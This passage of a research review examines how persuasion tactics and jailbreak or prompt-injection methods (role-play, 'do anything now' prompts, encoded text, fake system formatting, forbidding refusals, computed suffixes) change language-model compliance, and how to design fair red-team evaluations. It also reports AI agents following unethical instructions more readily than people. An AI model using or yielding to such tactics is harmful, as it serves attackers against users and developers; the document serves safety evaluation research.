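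Wong and Maier compared their models with Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on new groups of people. The models' results matched the project's in direction and significance for 37.5% of the studies with personas and 7.7% without them, much lower than the 73% to 81% that Cui and colleagues report. Part of the reason may be that Many Labs 2 confirmed only 52.9% of the selected original findings, so a model that had learned the published results would disagree with Many Labs 2 whenever a replication failed. But failed replications can't be the whole explanation, because even among findings that did replicate, the models matched only 55.6% with personas and 16.7% without.

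The exaggeration also appears in newer experiments. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar that had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 often ranked the treatments well, but it estimated their effects at around twice the real size.

Some models show effects about as large as those on people, but one small model showed a far larger effect. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of news headlines with or without an AI-generated credibility label. They gave each model a description of each participant with the same headlines and labels, and analyzed the models' ratings in the same way as people's. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's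 ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in those of a Gemma model, and 16.8% in those of a small Llama model. The square roots of these values, which are on the scale of r, are roughly 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.41.

A model that tracks people's responses well on one task may not do so on another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement in one setting doesn't rule out systematic bias in another. It recommends collecting some human answers to the new question and using them to correct the simulated ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers could diverge from people's when a small change in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

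### Predicting a reply and giving one

In these projects, the model simulates a participant and predicts what someone else would do, whereas in the compliance experiments it has to grant or refuse a request itself. A model could correctly predict that half of a group of students would agree to the zoo trip after refusing something larger, and still be less willing to grant a request itself after refusing one. The two can differ because predicting what students would do doesn't trigger the model's refusal training.

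Giving a model a persona can also leave a tactic little room to change compliance. Bose tried to test reciprocity on gpt-oss-120B by having a scripted partner do it a favour, or not, before making a costly request. The model always complied, with or without the favour, when its instructions described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never complied when they described it as sceptical and independent. The favour had room to matter only when the model had no persona, and compliance was then 1.23 times as high after a favour in one version of the task but 0.77 times as high in another.

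Personas can also affect refusals. In a test of favouritism between two groups, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between them in 23.8% of trials without a persona, but in 2.5% or 1.9% with one. A simulated participant may therefore agree to something that the same model would refuse when speaking for itself. The inflated effects in the replication projects are a reason to expect large effects when models themselves are asked, but they are not a substitute for measuring those effects directly.

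### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would send people and models the same requests in the same words, with the same controls, and both would have to be able to grant each request. A question about how to make a drug would be unsuitable, since most people don't know the answer and researchers couldn't ethically persuade the few who do to reveal it. Jordan's requests for an opinion would work, because anyone can say which advertising agency they think is the most complacent.

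Each person would receive one request by text chat, after random assignment to the tactic, the bare request or a matched control. The same judges would label all the replies without knowing which came from a model. The analysis would then compare each request's lift in people with its lift in each model, including requests that one side always grants or always refuses. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.46 from a 29.3% baseline would take about 490 people in each group, which is feasible for an online study.

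Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the effects of compliance-gaining tactics on models and people. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents were much more willing than people to follow wholly unethical instructions from someone they were acting for. This difference in baseline compliance doesn't show whether a tactic would have a larger effect on models or on people.

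The closest to a fair comparison between models and people comes from tests of nudges, which change how a choice is presented without asking for anything. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a text version of a game from an earlier study of people, with matched trials. Players chose among baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was inside. Marking one basket as the default raised people's chance of choosing it from 51% to 88%. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini started at about the same level as people and rose to 100%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about 90%. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. But when the suggestion came after the player had chosen, two models switched less often than people.

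Being easier to nudge sometimes helped the models. The default was usually a good basket, and the models that always took it earned about 180 points per game, compared with 175 for people. Early suggestions were less helpful. GPT-4o earned 171 points without them, about the same as people. With them, every model earned less than 160, while people still earned 172.

All eight of those models are now old. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens and buttons. Preselecting a product raised their chance of choosing it from about 50% to 92% without reasoning and to 86% with high reasoning. These increases of roughly 42 and 36 points are close to the 37 points for people in the basket game. The tasks are too different to show that newer models have become as resistant as people, but the results don't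 suggest a large gap.

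## Do human taxonomies expose more failures than ad hoc jailbreak lists?

Effect sizes don't show whether a human taxonomy exposes failures that a jailbreak list would miss, because a tactic with a large effect may still expose only a few distinct failures. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would run the same number of attempts from a taxonomy of human tactics and from an ad hoc list, then count the distinct failures each exposed. The closest studies either measure only how often attacks succeed or use a taxonomy that isn't limited to human tactics. They suggest that working through a taxonomy makes a search broader but less successful per attempt, and that the taxonomy needs to include more than human tactics.

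### What the lists contain

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early set of 38,961 attacks that people wrote against the models of that time. The attackers considered about 35% of their attempts successful. Users of public chatbots also shared prompts that worked, such as those telling the model to play a character who can "do anything now", and researchers began to collect them. WildTeaming (2024) extracted tactics from prompts like these and recombined them automatically. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites both kinds of work as evidence that role-play and social framing are still common in jailbreaks and still succeed.

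The collections have since grown much larger. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged 20 public datasets of prompt injections, attacks meant to override a user's or an application's instructions, often from inside a web page or email that the model reads. The merged collection has 444,498 distinct attacks, but the original datasets had no categories in common. In the two contests that supplied many of the attacks, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal.

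Large lists can also be narrow. Damianakis and Psounis labelled a sample of attacks by how each was put together and found no social engineering in two widely used test sets, ASB and InjecAgent. In a third, AgentDojo, 89% of the attacks used social engineering. No attack in these three sets or in a newer one, AgentDyn, relied on a role or a fictional scenario.

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use a prompt-injection benchmark that grew out of a public competition, and that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of its attacks. Anthropic warns in its system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". All three companies also use attackers that adapt to the model.

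Adaptive attackers can also be narrow. OpenAI's attacker settled on a small class of strategies when the company trained it against a single defender, and Google now rewards its own attacker for finding new kinds of manipulation instead of new wordings. In Google's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker could only fake conversation turns. The general attacker apparently underused a technique that would have worked more often than the ones it chose.

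The current MLCommons benchmark, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), combines a list with a taxonomy. Maple, Yucel and colleagues collected known attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and sorted them into a taxonomy of eight categories and 17 mechanisms. They tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, each sent both plain and with attacks applied. The attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, along with those that wrap the request in a structured format. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests, perhaps because they recognised the style of the attack.

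The scheme makes the benchmark's gaps easy to see. The benchmark uses twelve attacks and assigns each to one of the 17 mechanisms, so at least five go untested. It also uses only single messages.

### Failures with no human counterpart

Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts prompt injections into six classes by which part of the text the attacker changes to make the model comply. The last two columns of the table give the share of attacks that used each class in 13 curated benchmarks and in a contest where people attacked a defended email assistant. An attack can belong to several classes, and the human counterparts are only rough analogies.

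| Class | What the attacker changes | Nearest human counterpart | Curated benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, such as by adding a step to the task | Simply asking | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, such as by imitating system formatting | A forged letterhead | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is, such as by encoding it | None | 5% | 69% |
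| Social engineering | The reasons for complying | Most of the tactics in human taxonomies | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as by inventing a role or a story | Make-believe | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, such as by forbidding a refusal | Demanding a yes or no | 8% | 12% |

Obfuscation has no human counterpart because it gives the target no reason to agree. It can work on a model because the model may read encoded text that its filters can't, or that its safety training rarely included. This class also includes the meaningless strings that algorithms find by trial and error.

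Social engineering accounts for seven of the taxonomy's 34 techniques. This count depends on how finely each class is divided and doesn't measure the share of failures that human tactics cause, but it does show how much an evaluator would leave untested by using human tactics alone. Damianakis and Psounis also compared their classes with 44 earlier schemes, including the 40 persuasion techniques in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). They found nothing in those 40 that corresponds to structural spoofing or output coercion.

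The contest figures support testing human tactics and technical tricks together. About two thirds of the attacks contained social engineering and about two thirds contained obfuscation, so at least a third must have contained both. Testing each separately could miss failures that occur only when the two are combined.

However, techniques without a human counterpart aren't always effective. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of attack. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate, at 9.4%, compared with 17.2% for the most successful family. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the dialogues, so participants' habits determined most of what the challenge tested.

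### Human tactics that lists omit or distort

A list of prompts can't easily include a tactic that depends on what the model has just done. Door-in-the-face depends on the model refusing the first request, which the tester can't know in advance, and the second request is often ordinary. In a list of single prompts, the second request would look like a direct request, so no such list could have revealed the gain that Jordan found on Opus 5.

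PIAtlas has a similar limitation, because Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately and treat the order of turns as a matter of delivery. They classify gradual escalation as commitment spread over several turns. That may be a reasonable way to label the text, but it assumes that escalation works through commitment, which the experiments on escalation haven't established.

A taxonomy can also lack a named category for some tactics. PIAtlas lists seven social engineering techniques: claims of authority, emotional appeals, urgency and threats, pretexts, commitment, social proof, and arguments or obligations. None is named for liking or unity, two of Cialdini's seven principles, although some of the finer subdivisions may cover them.

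A taxonomy based on human persuasion can also distort the tactics it includes. Zeng and colleagues list both foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, but they tested every technique in a single message, so the model never granted or refused an earlier request. They define reciprocity as matching the other person's language style, which has little to do with returning a favour, and they list favours separately. A weak result for "reciprocity" in their study is therefore not evidence about the principle Cialdini described.

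### Forty techniques on the models of 2023

Zeng and colleagues drew their 40 techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite a request using any of them. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later studies have reused the list.

In their first experiment, they looked for patterns across techniques and kinds of harm. They took 42 harmful requests, three from each of 14 categories, and produced 20 versions of each request for every technique, or 33,600 prompts in all. They tested these on GPT-3.5, which blocked the plain requests. They counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

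Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats were less effective. The ranking depended on the request. Logical appeals did very well on requests for unauthorised legal advice and less well on political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals did better on campaigning. An evaluator who tested only one technique on one kind of request could easily have misjudged both.

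This experiment had no matched controls, so the named techniques may not be what made the prompts succeed. One published example of an emotional appeal describes the suffering that bombs cause, but also claims the user is working on ways to detect them. The model might have responded to the emotion, the innocent purpose or both. Zeng and colleagues checked the prompts and found that 92.9% used the intended technique, but this doesn't show that those prompts used nothing else.

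The second experiment used 50 harmful requests and five models. Each trial went through the 40 techniques in turn, each in a new conversation, until one succeeded. After ten trials, at least one prompt had succeeded for 92% of the requests on Llama 2 7B, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4.

That allows up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a 0.63% chance would be enough to reach 92% (1 − 0.9937⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92). The real chances surely varied, and many requests succeeded much sooner, but the 92% figure is almost no evidence of how well a typical technique works. It also doesn't show that variety helped, since *MT-JailBench* found that repeated sampling can rival a pool of named strategies.

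Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with automated attacks, running three trials and matching the number of prompts. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt after each failure, and GCG computes a meaningless string to add to the request.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 persuasion techniques | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
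| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's different training method may be the reason. The 40 human techniques exposed no failures in either model, while PAIR exposed two in each and GCG exposed two in Claude 2. These counts are tiny and could reflect luck, but they show that a taxonomy with a far better success rate on three models can miss every failure that cruder methods find on another.

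The taxonomy's higher rates on the other three models are good evidence that it generated attacks effectively. They don't show that it exposed more kinds of failure, because each request counted once, however many techniques worked on it. Defences that Zeng and colleagues designed against persuasion also worked against other attacks, which hints that the failures overlapped.

### What PsychJail measured

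Feng and colleagues gave the same 40 techniques to a small language model and trained it to attack others. In each of up to five turns, the attacker assessed the target's last reply, chose a tactic and wrote a message. The training rewarded the attacker for drawing out a harmful reply as early as possible. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, all small open models.

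PsychJail succeeded 87.3% of the time on average, compared with 86.2% for TROJail, a multi-turn attack with no taxonomy of tactics. Those averages give three test sets equal weight, although one has 55 requests and another has 288. Counting every request equally, PsychJail succeeded on 1,896 of 2,172 and TROJail on about 1,886, a difference that could easily be chance. TROJail did slightly better on the Llama model. Feng and colleagues tested their system with other parts removed one at a time, but not without the list of tactics. The results therefore give little reason to think that the taxonomy raised the success rate. They also don't show whether it improved coverage, because nobody labelled TROJail's messages by tactic.

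PsychJail succeeded with its first message 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, which accounted for about 67% to 84% of its eventual successes. The study therefore mainly tests opening messages, even though the attacker could hold a conversation.

Feng and colleagues compared the models by how often each tactic succeeded when the attacker used it on a model that hadn't yet complied. On Llama, logical appeals succeeded 53% of the time and storytelling 38%. On Qwen, storytelling succeeded 63% of the time, logical appeals 47% and appeals to evidence 34%. Gemma complied mostly in response to storytelling (47%). Mistral complied in response to a wider range of tactics, including some based on commitment or relationships, but those made up only 7.8% of the successes against it. Feng and colleagues suggest personalities for the four models, such as "rationalist" for Llama, but say these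 are conjecture.

The percentages don't measure how much each tactic increased compliance, because there was no plain request or matched control to compare each message with. The tactics were also used in different situations. A tactic that the attacker used mainly on later turns was applied to requests on which an earlier attempt had already failed, so its success rate would look worse than that of an equally good opening tactic.

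The attacker ended up using very little of the 40-tactic taxonomy, because the training rewarded only success. Feng and colleagues measured the variety of successful tactics with Shannon entropy, which is higher when successes are spread over more tactics. It was 1.08 bits for Gemma and 1.78 for Mistral, equivalent to 2.1 and 3.4 equally common tactics (2 raised to the power of the entropy).

### Why an unused tactic isn't a harmless one

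PsychJail's attacker never used 13 of the 40 tactics, including reciprocity, scarcity, loyalty appeals, rumours and false information. These tactics therefore have no success rates, and the four models may still be vulnerable to them. The reward made the attacker repeat whatever worked early in training, so it could have dropped tactics that worked nearly as well or that it initially used clumsily.

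Even a few failed attempts would be weak evidence that a tactic doesn't work. Feng and colleagues interpret a tactic's success rate only if the attacker used it at least 15 times. A tactic that failed all 15 times could still have a true success rate as high as 18%, because a tactic with that rate would fail 15 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

A tactic that one attacker leaves unused can also be common in an attacker trained for a different goal. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) extended the same taxonomy to 42 strategies and trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials, with another model as the juror. When the juror began with a low belief in the defendant's guilt, the trained prosecutor used false information in nearly every game. False information was also among the strategies most strongly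 associated with a change in the juror's belief, after adjustment for the case and the experimental setup. This doesn't show that false information would have worked for PsychJail, because changing a juror's belief isn't the same as getting a model to grant a harmful request. It does show that an attacker's choice of tactics depends on what it was trained to do, so that choice isn't a reliable guide to what models can resist.

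### A high success rate can come with poor coverage

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports both the number of unique vulnerabilities found in a given time and coverage, which it defines as how many of six threat categories contain at least one vulnerability. A method that found a thousand vulnerabilities in one category would therefore have lower coverage (one of six) than a method that found one in each category (six of six).

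A method with a higher success rate can have lower coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system for AI agents. A search that kept improving attacks that already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities. A search that kept trying new attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

Damianakis and Psounis found the same trade-off with *AutoPI*, which uses PIAtlas to guide its attacks. One strategy was to repeatedly rework a single attack already known to be good. Another was to write an attack for each of the taxonomy's 132 subdivisions, then rework those that failed. Both strategies allowed up to 529 attempts at each AgentDojo scenario against the open model Qwen3.6-35B.

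| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Rework one strong attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Go through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

This is the best evidence that a taxonomy can improve coverage at an equal budget. But the comparison is with a single attack, so it probably overstates the taxonomy's advantage over a varied list of attacks.

A fairer comparison is with PIMiner, an attack method that collects strategies that have worked and reuses them, much as people do when they compile a jailbreak list. With the same amount of computing, PIMiner broke 57.3% of the scenarios, compared with 42.9% for the taxonomy. But PIMiner's successes covered only 22 techniques, even in a longer run beyond that budget. The number of successes in each sample could explain part of the difference in coverage, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared 98 successes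 from each method. The taxonomy still covered more techniques, but only 22.9 compared with 20.4.

The measure also favours the taxonomy, because the same scheme generated the attacks and counted them. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis labelled every attack from its text, not from the attacker's stated intention. They also used two language models, both independent of the taxonomy, to measure how far apart the attacks were in meaning and form. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched the taxonomy-guided attacks on one of these measures and beat them on the other. The taxonomy-guided attacks led on both only when the comparison excluded scenarios that the standard attack could already break. So the claim that they were more varied depends partly on how variety is defined.

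None of this isolates the value of human tactics, which make up about a fifth of the taxonomy. There is some evidence that attackers can find these tactics without a taxonomy. A rival called Climbing the Hill learned by trial and error, and more than 99% of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority. Including a tactic in a taxonomy ensures that someone tries it, but they may still use it badly. The taxonomy-guided search never succeeded with an emotional appeal, although one of its rivals did.

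Poor coverage also matters after the test, because developers use successful attacks to train the next model. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which the attacks added to the training data clustered around two templates. After this training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Estimating the failures that both methods miss

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with both methods. The human taxonomy exposes 40 distinct failures and the ad hoc list exposes 50, including 20 that the taxonomy also exposed. Together they expose 40 + 50 − 20 = 70. The list exposed more, but without the taxonomy the evaluator would have missed 20 failures.

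Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch carries the mark. Here, the taxonomy's 40 failures are the marked fish. The list found 20 of them, or half. If it also found half of all the failures in the model, then its 50 are half of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100$$

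By this estimate, 30 failures remain undiscovered. Chance alone makes the figure uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76 to 121.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the list is as likely to find a failure the taxonomy found as one it missed. That assumption is probably false for language models, and it can fail in either direction. All three models in this table would produce the same results of 40, 50 and 20.

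| Invented model | Type of failure | Number | Taxonomy finds | List finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 failures | All equally easy to find | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| B, 200 failures | Easy | 40 | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| | Hard | 160 | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| C, 80 failures | Human tactics | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| | Encoded text | 30 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The estimate is correct for model A. For model B, both methods tend to find the same easy failures, so the overlap is misleadingly large and the estimate is only half the true total. For model C, the taxonomy can't find failures that involve encoded text, so the overlap is misleadingly small and the estimate is too high.

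Real models probably have both problems, and the results can't show which is larger. The estimate also leaves out any failure that neither method could find. For instance, if the taxonomy and the list both consist of single messages, neither can reveal a failure that appears only after a real refusal, and the overlap between them will give no sign of it.

The estimated total also depends on what counts as the same failure. If ten of the 20 matches turned out to be different weaknesses, the overlap would fall to ten and the estimate would double to 200. Broad categories lower the estimate because different weaknesses then count as matches.

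In *AutoPI*, for example, the taxonomy-guided search succeeded with 31 techniques and the three competing methods together succeeded with 28, with 25 in common. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 31 × 28 / 25 = 34.7 techniques. This is close to the 34 in the taxonomy, and the four methods together did succeed with all 34. However, the taxonomy sets the total in advance, so the match is less impressive than it looks. An attack that used an unknown 35th technique would have received one of the existing labels, or none.

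### Arguments for taxonomies and for lists

One argument for taxonomies is that they make gaps visible. Nobody can tell what is missing from an unsorted list of prompts, but Damianakis and Psounis could see that six of the collections they labelled contained no output coercion. However, a taxonomy reveals gaps only in the categories it includes. A test could cover all of Zeng and colleagues' techniques and still contain no fake system formatting. Categories can also overlap, as Kellermann and Cole complain, so one that looks empty may already be covered under another name.

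A taxonomy can also make results easier to interpret. Knowing that a model often complies with logical appeals is more useful to a developer than knowing that 40% of a list worked, if the appeal is the cause. Feng and colleagues had two other models check whether PsychJail's messages used the intended tactics, and both agreed that they did in 85.7% of cases. That supports the labels, but a message can make a logical appeal and also supply a harmless setting for the request, and either could be why the model complied.

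The argument that taxonomies help with comparisons over time is probably stronger. Developers can train a model on any public list, which improves its score without necessarily making it safer. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret partly for this reason. With a taxonomy, evaluators can write new prompts for the same categories each year. But the new prompts may be weaker or stronger than the old ones, and the wording of a tactic can matter more than the choice of tactic. A fixed secret list avoids this problem, although it gradually stops representing current attacks.

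The main argument for ad hoc lists is that they record what attackers do. Obfuscation was about 13 times as common in the email contest as in the curated benchmarks, so an evaluator who had relied on the benchmarks would have badly underestimated its popularity. But a tactic's popularity depends on the contest's rules, the defences in place and which tricks people have heard of, and attackers may switch tactics when the defences change. Because few attempts in such contests succeed, most entries on a raw list are failed attempts.

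Lists are also better at finding failures peculiar to models. Research on human persuasion would never have suggested adding a string of random-looking characters to a request. People discovered this trick by experimenting on models, and they will probably find the next one the same way. A taxonomy can add these tricks later if its categories describe how an attack affects a model. When Damianakis and Psounis checked the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes, they found none that needed a seventh class. But about half of those categories described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reached the model, so the check covers fewer kinds of attack than the total suggests.

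## How should a test across a whole taxonomy be designed?

Suppose an evaluator wants to test all 40 tactics in a taxonomy on a new model to find out how much each one raises compliance. People will likely use the results to compare tactics, and later to compare this model with its successor. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

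### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues explain coherence with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which nobody would accept however many patients took part. They found a similar mismatch in a 2023 jailbreak paper, which reported that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, the attack that adds a computed string. The settings method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

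In a partial rerun of the experiment on the same family of old Llama models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. The apparent advantage of some settings therefore came from counting the best of many replies.

A taxonomy test can compare tactics unfairly if it counts a request as broken when any wording works, and one tactic has ten wordings while another has three. The comparison can also be unfair if each tactic gets its own requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mismatch to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. A fair test uses the same requests, number of wordings and number of tries for every tactic.

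Measurements can be invalid because of the requests or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten of which concerned political activities. They concluded that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten, arguably for seven, and not for the other two. Several prompts asked whether the model could write campaign material but didn't ask it to write any.

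A judge's errors change a success rate in a predictable way. If α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The formula explains why two equally unsafe systems in their example have measured rates of 60% and 46%. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku according to a rule-based judge (40% vs. 24%), but less often according to ChatGPT (36% vs. 64%).

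### Defining the quantity

The evaluator should therefore define the lift before writing any prompts. For tactic *t* on one version of a model, a reasonable definition is

$$L_t = \text{average over } w \text{ and } r \text{ of } \left[\,p_t(w,r) - p_c(w,r)\,\right]$$

where *p*ₜ(*w*, *r*) is the chance that the model grants request *r* in one try when wording *w* of the tactic accompanies it, and *p*꜀(*w*, *r*) is the chance with that wording's matched control.

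The average can describe only the wordings and requests in the test, or all similar ones that someone might have written. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, draws this distinction for benchmark questions. The margin of error is larger when the average describes all similar questions, so two models can differ clearly on the questions tested but not on the wider set. "Flattery raises compliance by ten points" is a claim about flattery in general, so its margin of error has to allow for the choice of wordings and requests.

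The definition should also specify the model's settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing a model's randomness just to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under study. The evaluator should normally use the settings that ordinary users get.

### Tactics and wordings

Each tactic needs a definition that a coder can apply by reading the prompt. An appeal to authority might be defined as a message saying that a named person or institution with relevant expertise approves of the request. Two coders who didn't write the prompts should then classify the tactic prompts and controls in random order. If they can't tell moral appeals from appeals to values, the evaluator should merge the categories or redefine them before testing. The coders should also note any other tactic they see, and any innocent reason for the request, because either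 could cause an increase in compliance.

Several people should write the wordings, preferably without seeing how the model responds. Revising a prompt until it works measures what a skilled persuader can achieve with the tactic. That may be more important for security, but then every tactic needs the same amount of revision. Otherwise the ranking of tactics will partly reflect how much work went into each one.

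### Requests, including harmless ones

A tactic's effect is clearest on requests that a model sometimes grants, but these requests differ between models, so a set that is borderline for one may be easy for another. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* checked the six substances from the Wharton study with new cold asks. GPT-5 mini refused five of them at least three times out of four, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only one that often.

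It's safer to sample requests from a stated population, then use cold asks to sort them by whether the model always refuses, sometimes grants or always grants them. The evaluator can report the lift for each group and for the whole sample. If 10% of the requests are in the "sometimes grants" group, and a tactic adds 30 points there and nothing elsewhere, the overall lift is 3 points. An evaluator who reports only the 30-point lift should explain how those requests were selected.

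The tactic-free trials used to select requests can't also serve as the baseline. Jordan selected borderline requests from public benchmarks. Models granted these requests 42.3% of the time during selection, but only 23.1% when asked again. Compared with the earlier rate, a tactic with no effect would have appeared to reduce compliance.

The sample also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look robust. In Jordan's screening, Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, but also 45% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject. Gemini 3 Flash refused 82% and 15%, respectively. Haiku's higher refusal rate on harmful prompts may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. Older sets of harmless prompts are now too easy to reveal such reluctance. On XSTest, none of the six models refused more than 3%.

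The evaluator should add the tactics to the harmless requests too. If a model becomes less willing to answer a harmless question when a user mentions being a doctor, its resistance to false claims of authority also makes it less helpful to real doctors.

### Controls and checks

Every request should be sent to the model on its own, with each tactic, and with the matched control for each wording. Comparing a tactic with the request alone can lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with the matched control, as happened for several of the Wharton prompts.

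Tactics that depend on an earlier request also need controls with the same number of turns. A full set would include first requests that the model grants and first requests that it refuses, each on both the same subject and an unrelated one. The test should still include the cold ask, because Jordan found that even a harmless first question could lower compliance.

The evaluator must also check that the sequence happened as planned. In Jordan's main experiment, judges agreed that the model had declined at least part of the large request in 82% to 100% of conversations, depending on the model. The main analysis should keep all conversations, including those where the model unexpectedly agreed. Dropping them would compare only the conversations in which the model happened to be strict with an unselected control group. A second analysis can drop them to see whether the result changes.

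Every condition should get the same number of tries, and one is the simplest choice. Researchers interested in persistent users can also report success within ten tries, provided the cold ask and the matched control also get ten.

### Refusals and blocks

A reply that didn't come from the model needs its own label. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts that Jordan sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Counting both as refusals would have given the model a refusal rate of 23.6%, with almost three-quarters of it due to the filter. Providers usually report a block in the technical data returned with the reply. The evaluator should give the block rate for each condition, because a tactic's wording might trigger the filter or avoid triggering it.

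Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" is a poor way to find refusals. In Jordan's screening, it overestimated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate (32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the judges) because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. It underestimated the rate for Opus 5 (7.0%, compared with 11.5%).

### Choosing and correcting the judges

The judges should see the request and the reply but not the tactic, and should record partial answers separately. They should preferably come from a different company than the model under test. Jordan reports that in the Wharton study, GPT-5 mini scored the replies, including its own.

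The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found this bias, including one that used detailed scoring rules. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of it. But judges from other families needn't cost more, so they are worth using as a precaution.

Agreement between automated judges doesn't show that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models, and people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than chance on average. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

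That sample understates how accurate judges would be in ordinary use, because it leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Accuracy also varied with the attack, the model and the subject, which is a more serious problem for a taxonomy test. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate fell to last place after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generates many replies, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of judge substantially affected reported success rates.

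People should therefore label a random sample of replies for each model and, if possible, for each tactic and control. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed as refusals, or its missed successes will stay hidden. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

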